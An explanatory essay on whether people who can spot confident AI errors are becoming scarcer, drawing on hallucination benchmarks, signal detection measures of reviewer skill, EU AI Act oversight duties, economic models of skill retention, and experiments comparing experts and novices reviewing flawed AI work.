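# Are we losing the people who can recognise confident AI errors, and how could we tell?

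## What a confident AI error is and what it takes to recognise one

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe it as a deliberate activity that an organisation has to assign to someone, and they judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. In medicine, software and many other fields, the people who check AI output learned to do so through years of ordinary work, such as reading scans or writing code. AI systems now do a growing part of that work, and researchers disagree about whether the ability to check is shrinking as a result.

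*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of this kind of mistake. The study used a task that a large US software company had set for data-science job applicants, who had to use data about how employees work to build a model that predicts which of them will leave. The dataset doesn't record who left, as the brief states. An AI agent that receives the brief in a single prompt makes up a "left the company" label from other columns in the data, then trains a model to predict that label from the same columns. The model's reported accuracy is about 90% or more.

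Suppose the agent labels employees as leavers if they send many late-night emails and rarely meet their manager. A model given email times and meeting counts will learn this rule almost perfectly, whether or not those employees ever resign. Data scientists call this label leakage. The 90% measures how well the model has learned the agent's rule and provides no information about resignations.

A novice can easily accept this result because the code runs, the notebook looks complete, and the headline number is high, which in most settings is good news. An experienced analyst is more likely to find the number suspicious, because people resign for many reasons that leave no trace in a calendar. They are also more likely to check where the label came from, though nothing in the output prompts them to. Two of the experts in the study noticed the circularity, and none of the novices did. The agent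 ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones, so the case is better evidence of what these errors look like than of how often today's best systems make this one.

A confident error is a wrong AI output that expresses no doubt and shows no other surface sign of being wrong. This definition applies whatever happens inside the model. Examples include a made-up citation in perfect format and a fluent scan report that omits a lesion.

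Checking skill is a person's ability to tell sound work of a given kind from wrong work without help from an AI tool. It is specific to the kind of work, so an analyst who spots label leakage at once may be unable to find the errors in a contract. Checking skill also differs from unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task itself without the AI tool. The two probably go together, but someone can write good code and review other people's code badly. Learning a skill while using AI is a third outcome. Many studies measure one of these and draw conclusions about another, which causes much of the disagreement in this field.

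### How often the leading models are wrong without showing it

No one publishes a general rate of confident error. The nearest public measure is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which penalises wrong answers but not declining.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first in the current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model is wrong on about 12% of questions and gives a partial answer or none on about 9%. When it does not get a question right, it therefore gives a wrong answer more than half the time, a share the benchmark calls the hallucination rate. The rate is only 4% for Google's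 Gemini 4 Argon, but it is also low, at 8%, for a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B. A model can score well on this measure by declining often, even if it answers few questions correctly.

Newer models do not consistently improve on this. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from its predecessor's 92%, on an earlier edition of the benchmark whose figures are not comparable with the current ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted more questions than Fable 5 and got more of them right, but attempted a larger share of the questions it did not get right, 72.6% compared with 63.6%.

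A model's reported hallucination rate depends heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra and found that the rate was given as 4.2% in the early copies and 2% a few hours later. OpenAI described the changes as fixes. A reader could quote either 51% or 2% for the same model in the same month, both from published tests.

Questions of fact are also easier to mark than most professional work. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, came closer to office conditions by asking flagship models from six companies 41 questions about a synthetic folder of financial documents. When the folder held only the relevant files, the models gave wrong answers 10% to 17% of the time, excluding answers given after they ran out of search budget, which the study counts separately. When the relevant files were buried among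 others, the range widened to between 6% and 33%. The 6% rate, for Fable 5, is too favourable because the model ran out of search budget on 55% of the buried questions. Sánchez's own audit also found that several conclusions depend on how the grading program matched answers, so the range is rough.

A reviewer could cope with a fair number of errors if the model's stated confidence showed where they were. On some tasks it nearly does. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. In a chart-reading quiz that Sánchez ran, the same model stated an average confidence of 97.9 out of 100 and got 97.1% right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 97.8 but got 84.3% right, so a user who saw only the confidence figures could not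 have told which model was more accurate.

Harder tasks give worse results. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-6 Luna had to judge whether texts contained made-up content. On one type of error, it was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 0.55 to 0.95. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to forecast its own success on open problems in geometry. Its average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved 10.3% of the problems. These forecasts express confidence about a future attempt, which differs from confidence in a finished answer. Still, they had some value as a ranking. About 71% of the time, a problem the model solved had a higher forecast than one it failed to solve.

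An AI's stated confidence can help a reviewer decide which answers to check first. But high confidence is a poor reason to skip an answer, because the most misleading errors are in the answers the AI gives with high confidence.

### The worry, link by link

The argument that AI threatens expert oversight is a chain of five premises, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. AI systems go on making errors that look sound. The figures above support this for now. So do trials on real work: Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.
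2. Catching those errors takes checking skill in a person. Experiments that compare novices, experts and automated checkers on the same faulty work test this. An automated checker is a tool, possibly an AI system itself, that examines work for errors. If such tools catch what people would have caught, the argument stops at this link.
3. Routine work builds that skill and keeps it up. The relevant trials have people learn or practise a task with AI and then test them without it.
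4. AI takes the routine work away. Observation of hospitals, software teams and call centres bears on this, as do hiring figures for junior staff.
5. Nothing replaces the lost practice. Economic models ask who would have a reason to pay for a replacement. The records of pilots, accountants and chess players show what happened when earlier machines took over part of their work.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. The premises are not really independent, and most are matters of degree, so this calculation only illustrates that an argument can be plausible at every step and still be more likely wrong than right.

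*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that people stay competent to oversee a system through practice, but the system now does the work that gave them that practice. It also claims that better AI can weaken oversight. That may be true, but weaker oversight does not necessarily mean more harm. Suppose a tool gets 100 of every 1,000 items wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of those errors, so 20 get through. If a better tool gets only 10 of every 1,000 wrong and the reviewer, now out of practice, catches 40%, six get through. The public is better off even though the reviewer has become much worse. Weaker oversight is more of a concern where error rates stop falling or the remaining errors are especially harmful.

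The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation", a paper about operators in the control rooms of industrial plants. According to the summary in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the more an automated system can do, the more the operator's skill and grasp of the situation decline. The operator is then least prepared when someone has to step in. Bainbridge also saw that the first generation of supervisors hides the problem, because they bring skills from running the plant by hand. She doubted that their successors would have those skills.

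Her operators had one advantage over someone who reviews AI output, because a plant that is going wrong often sets off an alarm or pushes a gauge out of range. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, where a person takes control from a system that has failed or reached its limits, from error detection, where the person must first work out that something is wrong. They say success at error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and whether the available interventions work. Confident errors are by definition hard to detect, so catching them depends more on the overseer's capability.

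### Two readings of the evidence

Mitchell and colleagues take the strong view that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, produce more material than anyone can read and keep asking for permission until users approve without looking. Meanwhile, users get less practice at the kind of thinking that review requires. Because developers train models on human responses, the researchers add, careless approval can end up in the next model's training. They recommend that developers build deliberate pauses into their products and that employers rotate reviewers and protect time for practice.

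This position paper groups several problems together. Evidence of approval fatigue is weak evidence that people are losing a professional skill, because fatigue can set in during an afternoon and may be gone after a night's sleep, while a skill takes much longer to lose and does not return overnight.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, reviewed much the same literature and were less convinced. By their count, the field evidence that using AI leaves people less able to work without it consists of one contested observational study of colonoscopy, an analogy from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. They contrast this with research on earlier technologies. Two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' skills. Another, covering more than 400,000 older adults, linked general use of technology to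 a lower risk of cognitive impairment. They allow that generative AI may be different because it takes over composing an argument, while a calculator takes over only the arithmetic, but they call this a hypothesis.

Margondai and colleagues are right that the field evidence is thin, but the counterevidence they cite is also fairly weak. Some of it concerns cognitive impairment in old age, which is very different from a radiologist's ability to spot a faint shadow. The calculator studies are more relevant, but schools kept teaching arithmetic, and calculators almost never give a wrong answer that looks right. Neither body of research tested whether people could catch a machine's mistakes. The two papers also conflict less than they seem to, because one describes a mechanism that could do harm and the other reports that hardly anyone has measured that harm in the field.

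### Four problems with four remedies

Commentators often use "deskilling" for anything that leaves fewer AI errors caught. At least four different things could produce that result.

| Problem | What has happened | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Skill loss | A person who once had the skill has declined through lack of practice | Regular work without the AI tool |
| Failure to learn | A newcomer never acquired the skill, because AI did the work that would have taught it | Training in which learners attempt the work themselves |
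| Deference | A person accepts an AI output that they have the skill to reject | Fewer items per hour, or a rule that reviewers record their own judgement first |
| Fewer experts | Individual experts are as good as ever, but the profession has too few of them | Hiring and keeping junior staff |

Other authors call skill loss "deskilling", failure to learn "never-skilling", and deference "automation bias". *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, adds "mis-skilling", in which a learner picks up flawed skills that pass for real competence. This form of failure to learn is a serious problem for catching errors, because neither the learner nor the supervisor has much reason to suspect it. The paper recommends moving the learner from the AI's help to a human expert's.

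A remedy aimed at the wrong problem is likely to fail. A refresher course does little for a radiologist who has the skill to spot an error but defers to the AI anyway. Slowing the queue down does nothing for a trainee who has never learned what a missed fracture looks like. The problems also show up in different data. Even a careful study of experienced staff cannot detect a failure to learn among trainees, and testing individuals cannot reveal that a hospital has stopped training new staff.

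### Measuring how well a reviewer separates wrong from sound

Judging how well a reviewer recognises errors requires both the catch rate, which is the share of wrong items the reviewer marks as wrong, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items the reviewer marks as wrong. The catch rate is nearly worthless on its own, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect one.

Suppose two reviewers, A and B, each examine 100 wrong items and 100 sound ones. Both catch 80 of the errors, but A rejects 5 of the sound items and B rejects 40. A is plainly the better judge, even though their catch rates are the same.

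Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, turns the two rates into one number. It assumes that every item gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. The impressions from sound items form one bell curve and those from wrong items form another, further along the scale. The reviewer rejects whatever falls beyond some threshold. The sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

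d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, which is 0 for a half, positive for anything higher and negative for anything lower. For a catch rate of 80%, z is 0.842. A's false-alarm rate of 5% gives −1.645, so A's d′ is 0.842 + 1.645, or about 2.49. B's rate of 40% gives −0.253, so B's d′ is just under 1.10. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of zero, however often they flag an answer as wrong.

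The gap matters more in real work, where most items are correct. Suppose A and B each review 1,000 items, 100 of which are wrong. A rejects 125 items, and 80 of them (64%) are wrong. B rejects 440 to find the same 80, so only 18% of B's rejections are justified. Colleagues will soon stop listening to B, and the time the AI tool saved will go into rechecking correct work.

The index also helps to tell deference from a lack of skill. Suppose reviewer C catches only 50 of 100 errors but rejects fewer than one in 100 sound items. C's d′ is about 2.49, the same as A's, so C separates wrong from sound equally well but demands more evidence before objecting. C needs a lower threshold, not retraining, but the catch rate alone would not show this. In practice, though, a reviewer who trusts the tool may stop reading closely, which lowers d′ as well even though the skill is intact. A low d′ under ordinary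 working conditions can therefore mean that the reviewer either cannot recognise the errors or did not read closely enough to notice them.

### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act relies on people to oversee AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 14 mainly requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Mitchell and colleagues list what this oversight includes: monitoring for anomalies, staying alert to automation bias, and interpreting, overriding or disregarding outputs. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

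Neither duty applies yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amendment had postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other EU safety rules already cover, such as medical devices.

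The delay gives employers time to find out whether their overseers can do the job, but the law offers little guidance on how to do so. A hospital could try to show its overseers' competence under Article 26 with job titles and course certificates. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, requires deployers to measure that share, or specifies how often to reassess someone once judged competent.

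## Economic models of when the checking skill is kept and when it is lost

The AI Act leaves employers to decide how much checking skill their staff should have. Employers could let the skill fade through carelessness, but even a careful one who sees the loss coming may accept it, because keeping people in practice costs money. Doing a task by hand usually takes longer than using the AI tool, and the employer recovers the money only when the skill lets staff catch an error that would otherwise have been missed.

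### Why a better checker makes skill worth less

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff review work with the help of an automated checker. The reviewers draw on three sources of evidence: simple signs that anyone could read, their own trained skill, and the checker. Gan and Gan treat the three as independent, so their strengths add up. The unit is the square of the sensitivity index, because squares are what add when someone combines independent noisy readings:

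d′² = baseline + trained skill + checker

Their numerical illustration uses a baseline of 0.25 and a fixed false-alarm rate of 5%. That rate puts the threshold for rejecting an item 1.645 standard deviations above the centre of the curve for sound items. The catch rate is therefore Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the standard bell curve into the proportion of the curve below it.

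Suppose the staff have trained skill worth 0.48. With a weak checker worth 2.25, d′² is 2.98 and the team catches 53% of errors. One more unit of skill would raise the catch rate to 64%. With a strong checker worth 16, it would raise the rate from 99.3% to 99.5%. The practice costs the same in both cases, so an organisation with the strong checker has much less reason to pay for it. Skill would still be valuable if the checker failed, but the organisation weights that benefit by the probability of failure.

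Gan and Gan then calculate how much skill an organisation would keep to minimise the total cost of practice, training and missed errors. The organisation itself pays for all the harm its missed errors cause. It loses 15% of its trained skill each period and can replace it by setting aside routine work for practice or by paying for training. The table shows the organisation's state after the checker has worked for a long time, and what happens when the checker then fails.

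| Checker | Checker's d′² | Trained skill kept | Catch rate, checker working | Catch rate when it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the weak checker keeps all its routine work for practice, the one with the medium checker keeps 31%, and the one with the strong checker keeps none and pays for a little training. People with no training in the task would catch 12.6% of errors, so a catch rate of 21.5% means that most of the skill has been lost. But retraining begins at once, and after ten periods the gap between the strong and weak cases has narrowed to about six points.

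Even so, the organisation with the strong checker misses fewer errors over a long run of working periods and outages, 8.8% compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. It misses more during outages (41.3% against 23.0%), but its advantage while the checker is working more than makes up for this.

That comparison assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is running. Gan and Gan note that a single change to a system could both disable the checker and introduce errors. By their figures, if neither organisation changed its policy, the strong checker would lose its advantage once errors were roughly 2.7 times as frequent during outages as at other times.

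The illustration also assumes the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, with outages averaging about eight periods. Few employers would accept a tool that unreliable. If outages were rarer, the strong checker would look even better on average, but the organisation would have less reason to keep any skill, and the first day of an outage would probably be at least as bad.

Skill and the checker are substitutes here, but they can be complements, so that a better checker makes skill more valuable. In the model, this happens only when the false-alarm rate is below about 2.3% and the team catches fewer than half of the errors. At such low rates, a little evidence seldom pushes an item over the threshold, but it brings more items close to it, so the next addition has a larger effect. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, raising d′² from 1 to 2 adds 8.8 percentage points to the catch rate, and raising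 it from 2 to 3 adds 9.5. If a checker lets untrained staff catch half of the errors, the team is already outside this range, so the exception matters mainly for poor checkers. The model's simple addition of evidence may also be wrong for some tools. A tool that marks a region of a scan and leaves the diagnosis to the reader, for example, could be worth more to an expert than to a beginner.

A more serious limit is that, in this model, somebody notices the outage. A checker can also keep running normally while the work drifts beyond what it can judge, and its mistakes are then confident errors too. Nobody starts retraining, because nobody knows it is needed. The low catch rate could then last much longer than the table suggests, and staff who take the lack of warnings as good news may do even worse than the model predicts.

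### The reserve needed before training can help

Retraining staff after the checker fails does not help with decisions due before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan give an example in which staff lose 10% of their trained skill each period and new training first helps four periods after an outage begins. Until then, the existing staff must cover four periods. If they start with exactly the skill they need, they will have 0.9 of it in the second period, 0.81 in the third and 0.729 in the fourth. To have enough in the fourth, they must start with 1/0.9³, or 1.372 times the requirement. In general, the multiple is 1/q^(L−1), where q is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before training helps.

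Suppose staff are expected to catch half of the errors without the checker, at a 5% false-alarm rate. They would need a trained skill of 2.46 in the units above. If they began an outage at that level, they would catch only about 41% of errors by the fourth period. To still catch half by then, they would need to begin with a skill of 3.37, which is enough to catch about 60% at the start.

The organisation can hold less checking skill if trainees are due to qualify during those periods, or if checking by hand during the outage keeps people in practice. It can also postpone decisions or accept more false alarms for a while. In the illustration, letting the false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% lifts the worst catch rate from 21.5% to 50.6% without any extra skill, but it also sends a lot of sound work back for another look.

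### Fallback skill when workers can leave

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a worker's skill as valuable to an employer mainly because the worker takes over when the AI system can't do the job. The paper separates progress in capability, which is how good the AI's output is when it works, from progress in reliability, which is how often it works. In the model, if workers can't leave, the employer's decision about how much to keep them involved doesn't depend on future capability, because a working AI produces the same output however skilled the fallback worker is. The decision does depend on reliability, because a skilled fallback is worth less when the AI fails less often.

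A more reliable AI also makes skill harder to keep. In the model, a worker's skill holds steady if they stay involved in a share γ/(φπ + γ) of the work, where π is the chance that the AI fails, φ is the rate at which skill is learned and γ is the rate at which it erodes. With φ at 0.5 and γ at 0.3, as in one of the paper's examples, a worker has to stay involved in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 92% if it fails 5% of the time. The formula reflects an assumption that people learn best from a system that mostly works but sometimes breaks down, and the result can change if they learn in some other way.

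An employer whose workers can't leave puts most of its effort into teaching the least skilled, who have the most to learn and cost the least to bring to a useful level. That pattern can reverse when workers can move between two similar firms that pay the same wages. Each firm then attracts workers by offering work that teaches them something. It gains most by offering this work to people who are already nearly as good as the AI, because extra skill raises their future pay the most and involving them reduces output only slightly. As a result, beginners, who are the ones at risk of not learning, may get less practice.

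Mobility can also reduce training overall. If workers care little about what a job teaches them, each firm invests no more in training than a firm whose staff couldn't leave, and usually less, because part of the benefit goes to its rival. In one example with two identical firms, one builds skill while the other builds none and then hires people the first has trained. The second earns more per worker, 7.732 against 7.465. The example shows that free-riding can pay, but it gives little idea of how often, because its AI fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second.

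### How newcomers become experts

Both of these models begin with workers who already have some skill. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models how workers acquire it. In his model, novices learn by working beside an expert and end up exactly as skilled as that expert. Each expert takes on several novices, so the best experts' methods spread.

Automating entry-level tasks means that each expert needs fewer novices. Every novice still finds a job, but some who would have worked for the best experts now work for weaker ones, learn less, and later teach less. Output per period grows by a factor of (novices per expert)^θ, where a higher θ means that exceptional experts are more common. In Ide's main example, θ is 0.5 and automation cuts the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2, so growth falls from about 30% to 10% per period. Output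 jumps by 68% when the technology arrives, but after three periods it is about where it would have been without automation, and it is lower from then on. The discount factor in the example corresponds to periods of about ten years, so the gains last for decades.

Novices would pay to train with a top expert, and their payments might preserve the training places that matter most. But novices have no savings and can't borrow against skill they don't yet have, so the most they can offer is unpaid work. The best experts therefore ignore part of the value of their teaching when they decide how much to automate.

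Ide also shows that the opposite result is possible. If AI saves so much supervision time that top experts can run more projects, they may take on more novices in total. Technology that creates new tasks for novices speeds up learning, and automating tasks that teach nothing does no harm. He thinks the early evidence on junior hiring fits displacement better, but that evidence doesn't show which mentors the displaced juniors end up with. The number of junior jobs could stay flat while the quality of training fell.

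The experts in his model differ only in how much they produce, so the model does not represent checking skill separately. It is relevant to oversight only if we add the assumption that people who learn from better experts also become better at noticing errors, which seems likely.

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models the bargain between one junior and one employer. Juniors pay for their training by doing dull work for less than it is worth. According to Garicano's essay *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent, a law firm could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. If AI does the review, the associate can no longer pay for training that way. But AI may also make fully trained people more productive, which would give the firm more to gain from advanced trainees.

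The outcome depends on the ratio between what a fully trained person produces and what a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI produces. If the ratio is above e, about 2.718, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. This threshold comes from the bargain between the firm and the trainee. In a simplified version, a graduate produces X a year and a trainee works unpaid until graduation. A trainee who can already produce x a year could leave and earn x elsewhere, so the firm has to teach slowly enough that staying is worthwhile. With a discount rate r and T years of training, x at time t can be at most X·e^(−r(T−t)). The firm's discounted revenue from the trainee is then X·T·e^(−rT), which is largest when T = 1/r. At that length of training, the trainee starts out producing X/e a year, or 37% of what a graduate does.

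An AI that outperforms only people below the 37% mark does not change this training path. If it outperforms people up to half of a graduate's level, training has to start from there. At a discount rate of 10%, this shortens training from ten years to about seven. If the AI reaches 80% of a graduate's level, training lasts only a little over two years, and the firm has much less time to recover the cost of hiring and teaching. Falling below e removes the guarantee, but it does not by itself mean that training stops. Rayo explained in *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), an article in his business school's Kellogg Insight, that the result depends on whether AI raises the bottom or the top of the range faster.

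If AI has taken the easy work, juniors could in principle learn by doing the hard work. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) treats hard work as the only entry-level work that still produces experts, but giving it to juniors makes the firm's output worse now. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), expertise also declines without routine work, but simulated practice can replace some of that work. Simulation avoids the harm trainees do when they make mistakes on real cases, such as missing a patient's fracture. Experiments are needed to test whether simulated cases teach as well as real ones, and the answer probably varies by task.

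### What a profession knows in common

A reviewer's skill also depends on what the profession as a whole knows. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, which a community shares, from knowledge of a particular case. A good decision needs both. In an example from Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), an investor needs to know how shares differ from bonds and how much risk they can personally tolerate. People who work through their own problem learn about the case and also add a little to general knowledge. AI advice about the case removes much of the reason to make that effort, and the community then loses the small addition to general knowledge.

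Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, give a simplified version in which the stock of general knowledge settles at λe/δ. Here e is average effort, λ is the share of that effort that reaches the common stock, and δ is the share of the stock that goes out of date each period. If people halve their effort, the stock eventually halves. In the full model the loss can feed on itself, because general knowledge makes advice about a case useful. When people cut their effort sharply and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. More accurate AI can leave people worse off well before that point, while better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

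The collapse is conditional, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that Acemoglu and colleagues never estimated how sharply people cut their effort. They also object to the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This is a good objection, since people can learn from a proof or a tested program whether a person or an AI wrote it. But even a large stock of published knowledge is not enough for oversight, because somebody still has to know it well enough to see that a particular answer conflicts with it.

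That makes the most drastic remedy hard to justify on present evidence. The remedy, as the Stone Center summary describes it, is a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. The cap would certainly cause errors now, while the size of the loss it is meant to prevent depends on a number nobody knows.

### Whether wages and liability correct the problem

If experts become scarce, their pay should rise and more people should want to train. This argument has some support. Singh and colleagues show that firms may compete for staff by offering work that teaches, and in Ide's model automation itself makes expertise more valuable. But the argument faces at least three obstacles.

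The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that firms won't pay to teach skills that are equally useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the trained worker. Trainees have to pay instead, by accepting lower wages. This worked tolerably well while juniors could do useful work in exchange for training, but AI is taking over that work. Loans, subsidised training posts and contracts that commit people to lower pay after they qualify could all help, though somebody has to bear the cost.

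Training also takes time, so high pay one year can't produce an experienced radiologist by the next. The reserve calculation applies to a whole profession as well as to one office. Suppose a profession loses 5% of its experts a year and needs ten years to train a new one. If nobody were already in training, it would have to start with 1/0.95⁹, or about 1.59, times the required number of experts to avoid a shortage before the first trainees qualified.

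Employers can reward checking skill only if they can see it, and often they can't. Both Ide and Singh et al. assume that skill is visible and that pay reflects it. Two analysts using the same AI tool may turn in equally good reports for months, even though only one of them would notice a confident error. An employer who judges them by their reports has no reason to pay the better checker more. This is probably the weakest point in the case for relying on wages to preserve checking skill, and testing people directly would partly fix it.

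A hospital pays to keep its doctors in practice, but a missed tumour harms the patient. If the hospital is liable for only part of that harm, it will keep too little skill. Gan and Gan calculate the effect for an organisation with the medium checker. When it bears 30% of the harm, it keeps trained skill of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and catches 23% of errors at the start of an outage instead of 50%. If it bears less than about 3%, it invests nothing in skill.

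However, full liability does not guarantee good performance in an outage. The organisation whose catch rate falls to 21.5% already pays for all the harm it does. It has judged, correctly on the model's assumptions, that rare bad periods cost less than constant practice. Anyone who finds that unacceptable wants a minimum standard rather than the lowest expected cost. In the illustration, requiring staff to be able to catch half of the errors in any outage adds nothing to costs for organisations with the weak or medium checker. It adds about 15% for the one with the strong checker, whose costs are still the lowest of the three. If real costs are similar, a minimum standard would be a fairly cheap way to insure against poor performance in outages.

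### What is assumed and what anyone has measured

Gan and Gan describe their parameters as illustrative, and the other models also rest on quantities that researchers have barely measured.

| Quantity | What depends on it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| How fast unused checking skill fades | The size of the reserve | Assumed, at 10% or 15% a period |
| How often checkers fail, and for how long | Whether practice is worth its cost | Assumed, at a fifth of the time |
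| How much workers care about what a job teaches | Whether mobility helps or harms training | Surveys find that they care; the strength of the effect is assumed |
| Which mentors displaced juniors end up with | Whether entry-level automation slows learning | Press reports only |
| A graduate's output compared with that of a novice who just outperforms AI | Whether firms can afford to train | A firm could work it out from its own records |
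| How sharply people cut their effort as AI improves | Whether shared knowledge collapses | No estimate |

Some of the mechanisms have better evidence. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues in which young software engineers at a large company got more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they sat near experienced colleagues. He also cites Oyer, who found that economists who entered a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards. Both findings support the idea that a beginner's colleagues matter, but neither involves AI.

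On shared knowledge, Kallel and El Louadi cite a fall of about a quarter in questions on the programming site Stack Overflow in the six months after ChatGPT came out. People may have stopped working problems out, or they may have kept doing so where researchers can't see them. Records of AI use don't settle this, because, as Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, they cover what people produce with the tool, not what they could do without it.

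The rate at which skill fades may be the most useful of these numbers to measure accurately. With training four periods away, a loss of 10% a period requires 37% more skill than the target, while a loss of 1% requires only 3% more.

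## Experiments on who catches AI mistakes: novices, experts and other AI systems

Gan and Gan assume in their model that trained skill raises the catch rate, and that an automated checker adds to what a person can catch alone. Researchers can test both assumptions by giving people AI work that contains known mistakes. These experiments usually last an hour or two and test people with the skills they already have, so they can show who catches errors but not how those people learned to.

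### Experts and novices with the same faulty analysis

The hiring task with the missing label comes from a study in which Ma and colleagues watched 20 professionals at one technology company work with an AI agent. Five were data scientists, and the rest were software engineers, product managers and designers. Participants had 30 minutes to build the model with the agent while thinking aloud, and 30 more for two reviewing tasks without AI. Ma and colleagues classed eight as experts and 12 as novices, based on the participants' own ratings of their data-science experience and confidence.

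Fifteen of the 20 participants trained a model. Eleven of them, four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices, had label leakage in their notebooks and didn't notice it, so expertise made little difference to the finished work. Only two participants saw the circularity. Both were experts, but this is weak evidence that expertise helped, because two people picked at random from the 20 would both be experts about 15% of the time.

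The experts who did well looked through the data before letting the agent build anything, split the problem into steps, and questioned the agent's choices afterwards. Only four participants, all experts, questioned the output this way, and they included the two who saw the leakage. On average, these four had completed 16% of their notebooks when time ran out, compared with 79% for participants who reviewed the output only superficially. Other experts worked much as the novices did. One handed the whole job to three subagents and ran out of time before looking at the result. Three of the eight experts scored zero on questions about what they had just built; they may well have had the skill to catch the error but did not use it.

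Participants did the reviewing tasks without the agent. They had to criticise a plan and a notebook about how a company's staff were taking up Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Both were described as an AI agent's work, and Ma and colleagues had planted eight defects in them.

| Planted defect | Caught by (of 20) |
|---|---|
| People who never used the assistant are dropped from a study of who uses it | 14 |
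| Use is measured in only one way | 12 |
| Staff are grouped by department but not by seniority | 12 |
| A bar chart of three correlations is the main exhibit for managers | 8 |
| Any correlation above 0.3 is treated as a conclusion | 5 |
| The chart's scale makes tiny correlations look very different | 3 |
| The code does not do what the text claims | 0 |
| The write-up never says that the analysis found no relationship | 0 |

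A reader can find the first five defects from the text alone, but finding the last three requires comparing a claim with the numbers or code behind it. For example, the correlations in the notebook were all within 0.005 of zero, but the write-up covers only what a high or a negative correlation would have meant. Nobody, including the data scientists, pointed this out.

The study doesn't report these catches separately for experts and novices, or count false alarms, and half an hour is a short time for two reviews. Even so, the results make it hard to assume that an experienced professional who reads AI output will find its errors. Nobody could hand the reviews to an agent, so participants probably missed errors because they lacked skill or didn't look closely enough.

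### Doctors who receive wrong advice

More experienced radiologists were less often misled by wrong AI suggestions in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When they were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%.

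Experience clearly helped, though the most experienced group still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. How it helped is less clear, because the comparison doesn't include how each group would have rated the same 12 mammograms without AI. The inexperienced readers may have reached 80% on the others only by copying the AI's correct suggestions, in which case they lacked the skill to begin with. Or they may have been able to read mammograms well enough but deferred to the AI.

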